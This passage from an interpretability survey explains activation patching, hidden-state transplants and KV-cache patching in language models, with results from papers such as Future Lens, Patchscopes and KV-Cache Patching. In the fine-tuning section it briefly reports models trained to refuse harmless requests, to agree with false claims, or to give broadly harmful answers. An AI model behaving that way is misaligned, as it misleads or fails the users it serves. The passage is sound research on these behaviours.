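In the associative algorithm, layer 1 combines neighbouring reshufflings, so the second position holds $a_0a_1$. Layer 2 combines these pairs, so the fourth position holds $a_0a_1a_2a_3$, and layer 3 brings all eight together at the final position. This works because the grouping of the reshufflings doesn't affect the result:

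$$a_0a_1a_2a_3 = (a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$$

Li and colleagues also considered a fourth algorithm, in which a model computes the parity of the whole list in a few layers and works out the rest of the answer by doubling blocks. Any reshuffling can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Once the parity has reached the final position, patching a prefix that stops earlier can restore only the rest of the answer, so the average map has a region of partial recovery between the dark and bright regions.

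Researchers trained Pythia-160M and other small models on lists of 100 reshufflings. Some models produced the pattern of the associative algorithm and others produced that of the version that also uses parity, even when the models differed only in the order of their training data. No model produced the sequential or the parallel pattern. A sequential solution would need one layer for each reshuffling, and Pythia-160M has only 12 layers. The associative algorithm fits because it doubles the number of reshufflings it combines at each layer, so seven layers can cover 128.

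The results here also depended on the choice of prompt pairs. When the source and target lists had the same parity, both kinds of model showed the associative pattern. When the parities differed, the models that compute parity separately showed a nearly parallel pattern, with the parity settled around layers 3 to 5. Averaging over all pairs would blend these two patterns.

Li and colleagues point out that the patterns follow necessarily from the algorithms but don't prove that the model uses them. A prefix patch also doesn't show which positions in the prefix matter. To find out, the researchers set the state at one position at a time to zero. Every position was important in the earliest layers, and in later layers the important positions were increasingly far apart, as the doubling of blocks predicts.

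They also patched suffixes, which included every position from some point onward except the final token. The final token's state contains the accumulated result, so replacing it almost always destroys the prediction and would have hidden the effect of the other positions.

### Averages over outputs and positions

A single-position patch can fail just because the experimenter averages many outputs. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts missing values in tables. With one row to predict, the input had 265 positions. Patching the position of the missing value gave 100% recovery, and patching any other position had no noticeable effect. When the model predicted 64 rows and the output was the average of those predictions, no single position gave a meaningful recovery.

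If each prediction depends mainly on its own position, patching one position can change only one of the 64 numbers in the average, which is about 1.6% of the total gap if the gaps are equal. The difference between the two unpatched averages was also small, which makes the recovery unstable. The second result is therefore not evidence that the model spreads each prediction over many positions.

Replacing a whole layer in TabPFN gave about 100% recovery at every depth. Gupta and colleagues regard this as consistent with a highly distributed representation, but the result follows from the model's equations no matter where the information is.

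Replacing the output of one attention head at all positions, unlike patching a whole layer, keeps the rest of each hidden state from the target run. On a task with 50 input columns, recovery was 13% for the head at layer 5, −26% for the head at layer 17, and −19% for the head at layer 13. Gupta and colleagues could therefore tell heads and layers apart, which they could not do by patching whole layers.

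Patching a head at several positions at once doesn't show at which of them the head matters. Its effects at different positions may also cancel, as Haklay and colleagues found when they added up scores over positions. They describe a second error, in which a connection between two components that scores 1.5 at each of two positions totals 3 and outranks one that scores 2 at a single position. In GPT-2 small, this changed 17.5% of the connections ranked in the top 1%, compared with 3.6% that changed between different samples of the data.

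Keeping positions separate also gave Haklay and colleagues a more compact description of how GPT-2 small continues sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. When they selected connections at individual positions, they needed orders of magnitude fewer to reproduce the model's behaviour about as well as a selection that ignores position. A head that looks important when patched at every position is therefore worth patching again at one position or span at a time.

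## Transplanting one hidden state into another text

In a patch between "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", the target prompt supplies everything the two sentences share, including the need for a place name, so the patched state has to supply only the landmark. A transplant is a harder test because it puts one hidden state into a run on a different text, such as "Tell me something about". If the model then continues with "Paris", the city came from the transplanted state, or from what later layers computed from it, because nothing in the new text suggests Paris.

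Let $c$ be the receiving text, or carrier prompt, with $m$ tokens, and let $s$ be the state from the source run. A transplant after layer $\ell$ at the carrier's final position is then

$$M\big(c \mid h_m^{(\ell)} \leftarrow s\big)$$

The keys and values at the source text's other positions are not copied, so the model gets only the $d$ numbers in $s$ from the source. In the layers up to $\ell$, the patched position keeps the keys and values of the carrier's own last token, and tokens generated later can attend to them. Later tokens can access the transplanted state only in the layers above $\ell$. A transplant after the last layer has no layers above it, so it determines the first generated word and affects the rest of the text only through that word.

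### Future Lens

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, asked whether a single hidden state of the 28-layer model GPT-J contains information about words beyond the next one. GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The researchers copied the state at "in" to the last position of a generic prompt, at the same layer. To test later words, they appended the original continuation to the prompt one word at a time, for example adding "New" and checking whether the model predicted "York".

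Pal and colleagues compared four fixed carrier prompts, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", with learned ones. A learned prompt consists of ten trained vectors in place of word embeddings. They trained one for each layer on 10,000 states and left the model's weights unchanged. The training minimised the divergence between the transplanted run's prediction of the second word and the original run's. They also trained two linear models that predict later words from the state without a carrier.

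The test used 1,000 places in ordinary text where GPT-J predicted the next word correctly. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method matched GPT-J's own continuation, at the best layer:

| Method | Next word | Second word | Third word | Fourth word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| Fixed prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Linear model predicting the last hidden state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
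| Linear model predicting the word | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |

A model that predicts each word from only the previous word gets the second word right 20.1% of the time. The fixed prompts do only slightly better, but the learned prompt is more than twice as accurate. Accuracy on multi-token names like "New York City" was 44%, so the result isn't limited to such names.

The fixed prompts did better on the fourth word than on the second. The state is unlikely to hold the fourth word more clearly, so the appended words probably made later words easier to guess. Running the carrier with the same appended words but no transplant would measure this. Pal and colleagues have a baseline only for the second word.

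Accuracy for the next word was highest at the last layer, where the transplanted state almost determines the prediction. Accuracy for later words was highest in the middle layers, and Pal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes those words there. But the method itself causes some of the decline in higher layers, because a state transplanted there has fewer remaining layers in which to affect the appended words.

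Pal and colleagues suggest that a fixed prompt can fail because the information, even if present, is less prominent. With a learned prompt as context, the model's upper layers bring that information out. The linear models can't use those layers, which may explain why they did especially badly after longer tokens. After tokens of at least four characters, the learned prompt predicted the second word in 52.1% of cases and the better linear model in 24.4%.

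### Carriers for facts, tasks and topics

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) turned the transplant into a general tool in *Patchscopes*. The source and receiving runs can differ in text, position, layer and even model, and the experimenter writes the receiving text to draw out a particular piece of information. To find out whether a hidden state holds the largest city of the United States, they take the state at "States" from an ordinary sentence and use it to replace the state at "x" in "The largest city in x".

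In GPT-J, this method was significantly more accurate than a trained linear probe on six of twelve kinds of fact. It correctly named a company's chief executive in 47.8% of cases, against 5.0% for the probe. The comparison favours the transplant, which counts as correct if the answer appears within 20 tokens for at least one receiving layer, while the probe is scored on a single prediction. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the state stored the fact, because the model may identify the company from the state and retrieve the executive's name in its later layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that later computation can add information.

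Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, transplanted a task from one prompt to another by copying a hidden state. Given a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model answers "Yellow". They replaced "Corn" with an unrelated query, "Plum", and took the state at the final arrow after a middle layer. They then put that state at the arrow of a prompt containing only "Corn →". Because the state came from a prompt ending in "Plum →", it could supply the task but not the answer for corn.

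Across 18 tasks and several models, the transplant kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy the models reach when given examples. Without it, the short prompt reached only 10 to 20%. Cheng and Zhang's single-position patches failed to transfer tasks, but none of those patches was at the final position, so the two results are compatible. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the transplanted state is a linear combination of the examples that preceded it.

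*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) averages the outputs of selected attention heads over many prompts for the same task, builds a vector from these averages, and adds it to a hidden state instead of replacing the state. The effect falls to near zero in late layers, most sharply in the largest models. A vector that held the finished answer would still work there, so this suggests that the vector specifies a task for later layers to carry out. According to *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), function vectors can steer a model even where projecting its hidden states onto the vocabulary doesn't reveal the answer.

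Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, tested whether a model's activations at the line break before a paragraph encode that paragraph's topic. They asked Gemma 2 9B for two-paragraph texts, with each paragraph on a different topic, and copied the activations at the break between the paragraphs into a second run containing only a line break. They did this in every layer so that later words could not draw on any activations from the second run's own line break.

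A copy in every layer includes the last, which gives away the first word of the paragraph. They therefore compared the results with runs that received the paragraph's first one or two words instead. A separate model measured how far each text was from the original in meaning:

| What the run received | Average distance |
| --- | --- |
| nothing | 0.973 |
| the first word | 0.616 |
| the first two words | 0.303 |
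| the activations at the line break | 0.214 |

The activations were thus slightly more informative than two words. The original prompt had already named the second topic, so the activations could have encoded it without encoding any plan for the paragraph. With more complex topics, such as "alternative energy storage", the new texts often captured only part of the topic.

### From step-by-step reasoning to a direct answer

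In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before the answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) transplants hidden states from such reasoning into a prompt that asks for the answer alone. It uses the 1,319 school arithmetic problems in the GSM8K test set. Both prompts contain the same question, so the receiving text is more similar to the source text than the carriers in *Future Lens* are.

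Each transplant replaces the hidden state at the final position of the direct prompt with the hidden state of one reasoning token at the same layer. The model then continues the text freely. The experiment covered every reasoning token, at every second layer and at the last layer.

With the direct prompt, LLaMA 3.1 8B solves 8.7% of the problems and Qwen 2.5 7B 19.8%. With written reasoning they solve 84.6% and 89.2%. At least one transplant gave the right answer for 99.5% and 99.7% of the problems, including all but six of the 211 that LLaMA's written reasoning got wrong. But LLaMA's reasoning averages about 170 tokens per problem, so each problem had more than 2,500 attempts, and the rate for individual transplants is more informative:

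| Transplanted states | LLaMA, % correct | Qwen, % correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early layers | 19.6 | 24.9 |
| Middle layers | 31.4 | 27.9 |
| Late layers | 30.0 | 33.8 |
| First quarter of the reasoning | 33.6 | 36.0 |
| Last quarter of the reasoning | 22.0 | 23.2 |
| Verbs | 41.8 | 47.4 |
| People and objects in the problem | 36.1 | 39.6 |
| Results of calculations | 19.2 | 11.9 |
| Numbers that go into calculations | 13.2 | 11.5 |

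Most successes came from runs in which the model worked out the problem after the transplant. LLaMA was right 62.5% of the time when it responded to a transplant with full written reasoning, 51.8% with equations alone, and 10.8% with a bare answer, which is close to the 8.7% it gets without a transplant. States of verbs led to full reasoning in 30.4% of cases, while states of numbers mostly led to bare answers. This helps to explain why verbs work better than results and why the start of the reasoning works better than the end, which would be surprising if the transplant succeeded by delivering the solution.

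The last layer gives clearer evidence. Qwen's success rate was highest there, at 35.3%, even though a transplant after the last layer can change only the first word of the response. The model generates the rest from the question, the instruction and that word, so the transplant must work there by giving the model a better first word.

In one LLaMA example, a man buys a house, repairs it and raises its value. The written reasoning gave a profit of $120,000. Transplanting the last-layer hidden state from the word "increases" supplied only that word. The model began with it, then calculated the new value and correctly answered $70,000.

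When the model could write enough tokens, transplants from a single layer and relative position in the first quarter of the reasoning solved 80% of the problems, while no location in the other quarters solved more than 24%. LLaMA solves a similar share, 84.6%, when asked for reasoning, so this early state may mainly switch the model from answering to reasoning. When the model could write fewer than 25 tokens, transplants from the last quarter did best, but only after a search of 50 or more locations. Some later states therefore seem to hold an answer or something close to it.

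To show that the content of the states matters, Mehrafarin and colleagues turned each one towards a random direction while keeping its length. They did this for about 65,000 successful transplants on 100 problems. A similarity of 1 means the original direction, and 0 means one unrelated to it:

| Similarity to the original state | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Still correct | 100% | 82.5% | 67.0% | 33.3% | 20.7% |

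The direction of the hidden state clearly matters, but 20.7% of the successful transplants still succeed when a random vector replaces it. This isn't the success rate of random vectors in general, because the control used only transplants that had already succeeded. The control also can't show whether the state carries the solution to a problem or a signal to start reasoning, since a random vector would remove either. Transplanting a state from reasoning about a different problem would distinguish the two, as would giving the direct prompt the same first word without a transplant, but Mehrafarin and colleagues report neither test.

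### Which reasoning states recover the answer

In a follow-up paper, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) extended the experiment to 25 tasks with 9,120 questions. They called a state "recovering" if transplanting it gave the right answer and "failed" otherwise. In the late layers they tested, an average of 17% of LLaMA's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

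Mehrafarin and Konstas then trained probes to tell recovering states from failed ones and tested them on questions not used in training. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random recovering state above a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUROC averaged 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen. Since early states succeed more often, a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. When they shuffled the labels among states at the same position, AUROC fell to 0.55 and 0.53, so position explains little of the result.

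Probes trained on one task also scored above chance on another in 587 of 600 task pairs, for both models. Tasks therefore share some of the differences between the two kinds of state. One such difference may be whether the model answers at all, because a transplant that produces no readable answer also counts as failed. In the earlier experiment, nearly a fifth of LLaMA's responses were empty, noise or text without an answer.

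For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the recovering states to get $c^+$ and the failed ones to get $c^-$. They then built a direction $d$ and turned the state $z$ at the end of the direct prompt to point along it:

$$d = c^+ - 0.5\,c^-, \qquad z_{\text{new}} = \|z\|\,\frac{d}{\|d\|}$$

The new state keeps its old length and takes only its direction from the reasoning. They made this change once, at layer 29 of LLaMA's 32 and layer 25 of Qwen's 28:

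| Method | LLaMA, % correct | Qwen, % correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prompt | 46 | 52 |
| Written reasoning | 69 | 77 |
| Average of the question's recovering states | 80 | 82 |
| Direction $d$ for the question | 85 | 86 |
| Average of the question's failed states | 9 | 16 |
| Average of $d$ over all questions in the task | 46 | 50 |

The models wrote an average of 19 tokens with these directions, compared with 197 and 245 for full reasoning. The inserted vector's length mattered much less than its direction. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 87% at lengths from half to four times the original.

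These accuracies aren't comparable with those of ordinary prompting, because Mehrafarin and Konstas used the correct answers to sort the states. If the answer to a question is "True", the recovering states are those that make the model answer "True", and their average will probably do the same. In 22 of the 25 tasks, the model only has to choose from given answers. On one of these tasks, evaluating logical expressions, both models reached 100% with an average of two or three tokens.

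Mehrafarin and Konstas found that a direction averaged over a whole task doesn't help, and concluded that each direction is specific to its question. However, the average would also be useless if half the directions in a task pushed the model towards "True" and half towards "False". Applying one question's direction to another question would distinguish the two explanations. If this works whenever the two questions have the same answer, the direction mainly encodes the answer.

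The arithmetic results are harder to explain this way because the answers can be any number and the models wrote out short calculations. On GSM8K, LLaMA solved 86% of the problems, about as many as with full reasoning, using 39 tokens on average. Even the direction averaged over the task raised LLaMA's accuracy from 9% to 32% and Qwen's from 20% to 44%. A shared signal to write out steps would explain these gains, but the rest of the improvement depends on the question. Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a model to predict the direction from the direct prompt, without the answer, but the predicted direction didn't improve accuracy.

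### Controls for other explanations

A successful transplant doesn't by itself show that the information came from the state. Four other explanations need controls:

| Possible explanation | Control |
| --- | --- |
| The receiving text contains the answer, or enough to work it out | no transplant; the first word alone; a state from another source text |
| State and text form a combination that the model never produces | later neurons held to their normal range |
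| A learned carrier does the work | an identical carrier trained on states from the wrong texts |
| The state works because of the position it came from | states from the same position in other texts |

The receiving text can also interfere with a transplant. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues had a model describe a name from its transplanted state, the descriptions improved over the first five layers and then slowly got worse. They suspect that the placeholder "x" remained readable in the layers below the transplant. Copying the state in every layer, as Pochinkov and colleagues did, removes that problem but also reveals the first word.

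The second explanation applies to ordinary patches too. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate it with states that are points in a circle of radius $r$. Copying the first coordinate of the state $(r, 0)$ into the state $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle because it is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre. A single-position patch similarly replaces some of the numbers in a row of hidden states, and the resulting combination may be abnormal even though each state is normal.

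Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. They call it "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that ordinary text never uses, because the model can then produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so switching them off showed which interventions had depended on them. The distance between a patched state and its nearest normal states didn't identify these interventions. On a task about "he" and "she", its AUROC was only 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. This distance also means little for a transplanted state, because the model produced that state itself in another text.

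Liu and Chen had more success with a test of later layers. They reran each intervention while keeping every later neuron within its range in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the logit difference disappeared. The test's AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed neurons outside their range. In the three larger models, it fell to 0.39 to 0.70 when only the combination of values was unusual, so the test can miss a wrong mechanism.

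In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one method, which trains a patch while excluding the directions that normally carry the information. Liu and Chen patched between similar sentences, so their rates may not apply to transplants between unrelated texts. Their test would be particularly useful for Mehrafarin and Konstas's directions, which are made by subtracting one average from another and which the model may never have computed for any text.

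The learned prompts in *Future Lens* can't contain the answers to individual test cases, because the same prompt is used for all the states from a layer. But the prompt's ten trained vectors may encode which words commonly follow others, and the 20.1% baseline measures only guesses based on a single preceding word. Training the same kind of prompt on states paired with the wrong continuations would show how much it can learn without useful states.

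Finally, a moved state can keep traces of its old position. GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the embeddings, so its hidden states contain position information. LLaMA and Qwen add no such vector, but their states still contain some information about position. When Mehrafarin and Konstas gave each position in the reasoning an arbitrary label, probes could predict the labels with an AUROC of about 0.6. In *Future Lens*, the source texts averaged 535 tokens and the learned carriers had ten, so most states moved a long way. Padding the carrier until the two positions match would show whether the change in position lowers accuracy.

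## Replacing what later words read from earlier ones

After a patched model writes its first word, it predicts the next one at a new position. That position starts with the embedding of the word just written and gets everything else from the keys and values of earlier positions. A patch can therefore affect the rest of the text through the keys and values it leaves in the cache and through the words the model has already written.

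### What a patch leaves in the cache

Suppose a patch replaces the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. Later words will then read these keys and values:

| Position | Layers 1 to ℓ | Layer ℓ + 1 | Layers ℓ + 2 and above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| before $i$ | target's | target's | target's |
| $i$ | target's | source's | changed |
| after $i$ | target's | target's | changed |

In layer ℓ + 1, the keys and values at position $i$ are exactly the source's, because the model computes them from the inserted state alone. In higher layers, they also depend on what attention brings from the target's earlier positions. The keys and values at later positions first change in layer ℓ + 2, after attention in layer ℓ + 1 has carried information there from position $i$.

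In a model with 32 layers and a prompt of 100 tokens, patching the final position after layer 10 changes the keys and values for only 22 of the 3,200 combinations of layer and token position.

The case in the bottom right cell of the table is also a problem for programs that edit a long text and reuse the cache for the unedited part. *PatchKV* (2026) points out that the keys and values of unchanged words go out of date when an earlier passage changes. A formula can correct a key for a shift in position, but not for the change in content.

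A patch applied once lasts only if the program keeps the cache. If the program instead recomputes the whole text for each new word, the patch disappears after the first word unless the experimenter applies it again at the same position. Qasim and colleagues showed that recomputing doesn't change the output of an unpatched run.

### Separating the cache from the written words

If a patch makes a model write "Paris", the model may go on to describe France only because "Paris" is now in the text. To measure this, the experimenter can run the unpatched model on the text that the patched model wrote. Whatever part of the effect remains comes from the text, and the rest comes from the cache, which stores what later words read from earlier ones.

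Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, made this comparison for steering, which adds a vector to hidden states instead of replacing them. Their vector was based on the difference between a model's average states on passages about pleasant and unpleasant feelings. The model wrote six short passages about each of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and they added the vector only during the passages about one of them. They then turned the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

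In OLMo-2-32B, a more positive vector made the model favour the steered zone more. Part of the effect remained when the model reread the text without steering, and the rest came from the cache.

In a second experiment, the model wrote every passage without steering, and Berg and Kaiser added the vector only while the model reread the passages about one zone. The text was identical in all conditions, but the choice still shifted by about as much as the cache had contributed in the first experiment. The effect was robust in five of seven models. Random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects. Most models could still repeat the passages accurately, so the altered cache had not simply made the text unreadable.

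### One intervention or one at every word

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, compared brief and continuous steering in four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Steering only the final prompt token, or that token and the next four, often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to the model's other abilities. In one example, the model began with "Sorry" and then refused the request. That first word alone could explain the refusal. The first word is less likely to explain the results on two of the five tasks, where steering affected the format of a final answer that came after step-by-step reasoning. Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the altered states or the generated text carried the effect. Having the model reread the text without steering would help to decide.

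Steering at every word can compound, because each new word reads altered keys and values from the words before it and then has its own state altered too. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B through conversations of 20 turns. With one common method, the share of replies that were both fluent and on topic fell from 36% to 10%, because the model got stuck repeating itself. With a written instruction instead of steering, the share fell from 91% to 71%. By contrast, *VERS* (2026) steered a model at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer, and the effect stayed stable while the altered states changed other tokens very little. This may be because paragraph breaks are a small share of all tokens.

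Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, avoid compounding by editing one prompt token's stored keys and values once in every layer. The model doesn't process stored vectors again, so the edits at that token can't build on one another. By the time the last prompt token is in the cache, the model has already used it to choose the first word of the answer. The researchers therefore add a neutral token, such as a line break, to the end of the prompt and edit the token before it.

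Interventions in late layers change little of what later words read. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, pushed the hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B towards a different persona at layer 24 or 28 of 32, at every word. In three of four settings, 98% to 100% of the push was gone from that layer's state by the next word. The transformer's equations already predict this result, which the paper describes as a restoring response by the model. A change after layer 28 alters keys and values only in the layers above, so it can reach the next position's state at layer 28 only through the choice of word.

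Sun and colleagues then replaced stored keys and values after every word. The model played an anxious graduate of a coding bootcamp in the source run and a terse nurse in the target run. Replacing the keys and values in layers 9 to 20 produced 15.5 of the graduate's typical expressions per 100 words, while replacing those in layers 1 to 8 produced almost none. Replacing those in layers 21 to 31, or in all layers, also produced many of these expressions but made the text repetitive. The experiment used only one pair of personas and ten answers of 50 tokens per setting. The count also includes hesitations such as "um", which a failing model might produce anyway.

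### Copying the cache between two versions of a model

An experimenter who repeats a patch at every word needs a source run that grows along with the target run. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) used such a design to study fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a desired behaviour. Both runs contain the same text, but one uses the original (base) model and the other uses its fine-tuned version. Loos and Eberle fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices to add to them.

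A model fine-tuned to answer in German might do so because it reads the prompt differently or because it chooses words differently as it writes. If reading the prompt differently is enough, its cache should make the base model answer in German too. Loos and Eberle tested three levels of coverage:

| Level | Keys and values taken from the source |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt without its last token | all prompt tokens except the last |
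| Whole prompt | all prompt tokens |
| Everything | all prompt tokens and all generated words |

Even when the patch covers everything, the target model computes the newest position with its own weights before the program swaps that position's keys and values, so the target model always produces the next word.

Loos and Eberle fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B separately on 12 tasks. They then sampled 20 answers per prompt, using 43 to 150 prompts for each task. In Qwen3.5, 24 of the 32 layers keep a running summary of the text instead of keys and values for each token. In those layers, the patch replaces the summary.

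| Trained behaviour | Base model with the fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model with the base cache |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Habits: answering in German, writing in lower case, refusing harmless requests, reasoning step by step | mostly appears | mostly disappears |
| Dispositions: broadly harmful answers after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice; agreeing with false claims | appears to a substantial degree if the patch includes the last prompt token | mostly disappears |
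| Capabilities: extracting records in a house format, parsing commands, transcribing Georgian and Hungarian words phonetically | mostly doesn't appear | mostly remains |

The middle column shows whether the fine-tuned cache is sufficient, and the right-hand column shows whether it is necessary. The cache was both sufficient and necessary for most habits and dispositions.

Harmful answers were rare even in the fine-tuned models. Qwen2.5 gave them 7.2% of the time after training on bad medical advice. The base model gave them 0.0% of the time with its own cache and 4.8% of the time when the patch covered everything.

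There were exceptions. With the fine-tuned cache, Qwen2.5's base model wrote in lower case only about 48% of the time. Llama still reasoned step by step with the base cache, but its base model already did so fairly often. The fine-tuned models also became much worse at extracting records and parsing commands when the base cache replaced all of theirs. In parsing, 17% to 41% of these answers became repetitive, so part of the decline is a general breakdown.

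Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning changes the prompt's states in a way that activates behaviour the base model can already produce. A written instruction can also produce all four habits, but the house format for records appears only in the training data, so the base model can't know it. Whether the base model already has the ability may therefore matter more than whether we call the behaviour a habit or a capability. Step-by-step reasoning fits this view, because the base model already had that skill and it moved with the cache in the Qwen models.

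The result also doesn't rule out that a cache can carry a new capability. Loos and Eberle cite work in which researchers matched the performance of fine-tuning on reasoning tasks by training keys and values directly.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a similar experiment with hidden states. The experiment patched the base model's states at all prompt positions of one layer into a fine-tuned model that gave harmful answers about 32% of the time. The patch reduced harmful answers and, according to Loos and Eberle, worked best in earlier layers. This may be partly because an early patch changes the keys and values of more layers. Unlike with a cache patch, the fine-tuned model still computes those keys and values with its own weights.

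### Extending the patch one token at a time

Dispositions transferred much better when the patch included the last prompt token. The difference must come from that token's keys and values, which the model reads from the cache when it generates the second and later words of the answer. It can't come from the first word, because the target model generates that word in the same way whether or not the patch includes the token.

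To find other influential tokens, Loos and Eberle took the keys and values of the first $k$ tokens from the source, in every layer, and increased $k$ step by step. This is a prefix patch that covers all layers at once. They gave the target model an answer written by the source model and scored its predictions for each word of that answer:

$$s(k) = \frac{D_{\text{base}}(k)}{D_{\text{fine-tuned}}(k) + D_{\text{base}}(k)}$$

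Here $D_{\text{base}}$ and $D_{\text{fine-tuned}}$ are the average Kullback–Leibler divergences of the patched predictions from those of the unpatched base and fine-tuned models. The score is 0 if the patched predictions match the base model's and 1 if they match the fine-tuned model's. Divergences of 0.3 from the base model and 0.1 from the fine-tuned one give a score of 0.75, but so do divergences of 3 and 1, when the patched model resembles neither. Loos and Eberle acknowledge this weakness and note that the scores generally agree with the behaviour they observed in freely written answers.

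In Qwen2.5, when the base model used the fine-tuned model's cache, the score rose early for German, lower case, reasoning and two of the three kinds of bad advice. It jumped at the chat template tokens (the fixed markers around each message) and at the model's name in the default system prompt. It hardly changed over the user's message, then rose again at the template tokens just before the answer, moderately for most habits and strongly for dispositions.

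Qwen3.5 had no system prompt in this experiment. For habits and dispositions, the score had reached only 0.02 to 0.17 by the end of the user's message, so nearly all of the shift came from the few template tokens after it.

These influential tokens are the same in every training example, so Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning can store a behaviour at them, where it will affect any answer that follows. However, each jump measures what one token adds to a patch that already includes all earlier tokens, so it doesn't show that this token is enough by itself. The flat stretch over the user's message doesn't show that those tokens lack the information, because they may duplicate what earlier tokens supply. Patching only the template tokens would test both points. Loos and Eberle cite a related result for chat models, in which activations at the template tokens alone recovered much of the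 output distribution.

### How the training changes the result

Most of these experiments used LoRA with a learning rate, or training step size, of $10^{-5}$. For German in Qwen2.5, Loos and Eberle also tried other rates, with a patch that left out the last prompt token. The fine-tuned cache made the base model answer in German 78% to 97% of the time at every rate. But the fine-tuned model depended less on its own cache at higher rates:

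| Learning rate | German answers by the fine-tuned model with the base cache |
| --- | --- |
| up to $10^{-5}$ | about 0% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 64% |
| $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 86% |

At high learning rates, either the cache or the changed weights alone can produce German answers, so the cache is no longer necessary. Full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, behaved like LoRA at a learning rate about eight times higher. At the highest rate tested for full fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model answered in German at least 97% of the time, but its cache made the base model do so only 21% of the time. Whether a habit is mostly in the cache or mostly in the weights can therefore depend on the training run. For record extraction and parsing, the fine-tuned cache had no effect on the base model even at a LoRA learning rate of $10^{-4}$.

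All three models have 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the tasks are narrow. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026) provides some evidence from a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An updated version that read its predecessor's cache still gave many correct answers when tested on finding information in a text. This fits the finding that capabilities depend little on which version computed the cache, although the tests didn't cover newly learned skills.

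### Patching keys and values separately

Loos and Eberle always replaced keys and values together, and a hidden-state patch always replaces both. But patching a key changes how much attention a position receives, while patching a value changes what information the position passes on.

Gao and Gao used this to separate two facts in their lists of labelled sentences: the class of each sentence and the label that follows it. Suppose a prompt labels a complaint "bar" and a compliment "foo", and then gives another complaint. If the keys at the label tokens hold the class and the values hold the label, the model will look for a matching class and copy "bar". Patching both label tokens should then give these answers:

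| Source prompt | Keys only | Values only | Keys and values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels exchanged | bar | foo | foo |
| Sentences exchanged | foo | bar | foo |
| Labels and sentences exchanged | foo | foo | bar |

When only the labels or only the sentences change, patching keys and values together shows that the label positions matter, but not how they matter. When both change, patching keys and values together leaves the answer at "bar", even though each affects the answer.

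Gao and Gao found this division of labour in Qwen3-4B. They measured its effect in eight heads that attend sharply to labels of the matching class:

| Change in the source prompt | Full effect, nats | Eight heads' keys | Eight heads' values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels exchanged throughout | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence replaced by one of the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

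Replacing keys moved the answer in the expected direction only when the class of a sentence changed, and replacing values did so only when the labels changed. Across all heads in layers 21 to 29, the values at the label tokens accounted for 86% of the effect of exchanging the labels. Qwen's heads share keys and values in groups, and three of the 72 groups in these layers accounted for about half of the effect. Replacing random sets of three groups moved the answer by at most 0.03 nats.

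For the changed sentence, patching the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 produced −2.35 of the −2.87 nats. The paper's text calls this a patch of keys alone, but its table of effects lists the same number under keys and values together. The result for the eight heads is therefore clearer evidence for the role of the keys. The control for those heads used a sentence of the same class, which rules out an effect of the particular wording.

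In Llama-3.2-3B, changing a sentence had a full effect of only −0.23 nats. Gao and Gao patched keys and values together at the label tokens, one band of layers at a time:

| Layers | 0–6 | 7–13 | 14–20 | 21–27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect, nats | −0.02 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.04 |

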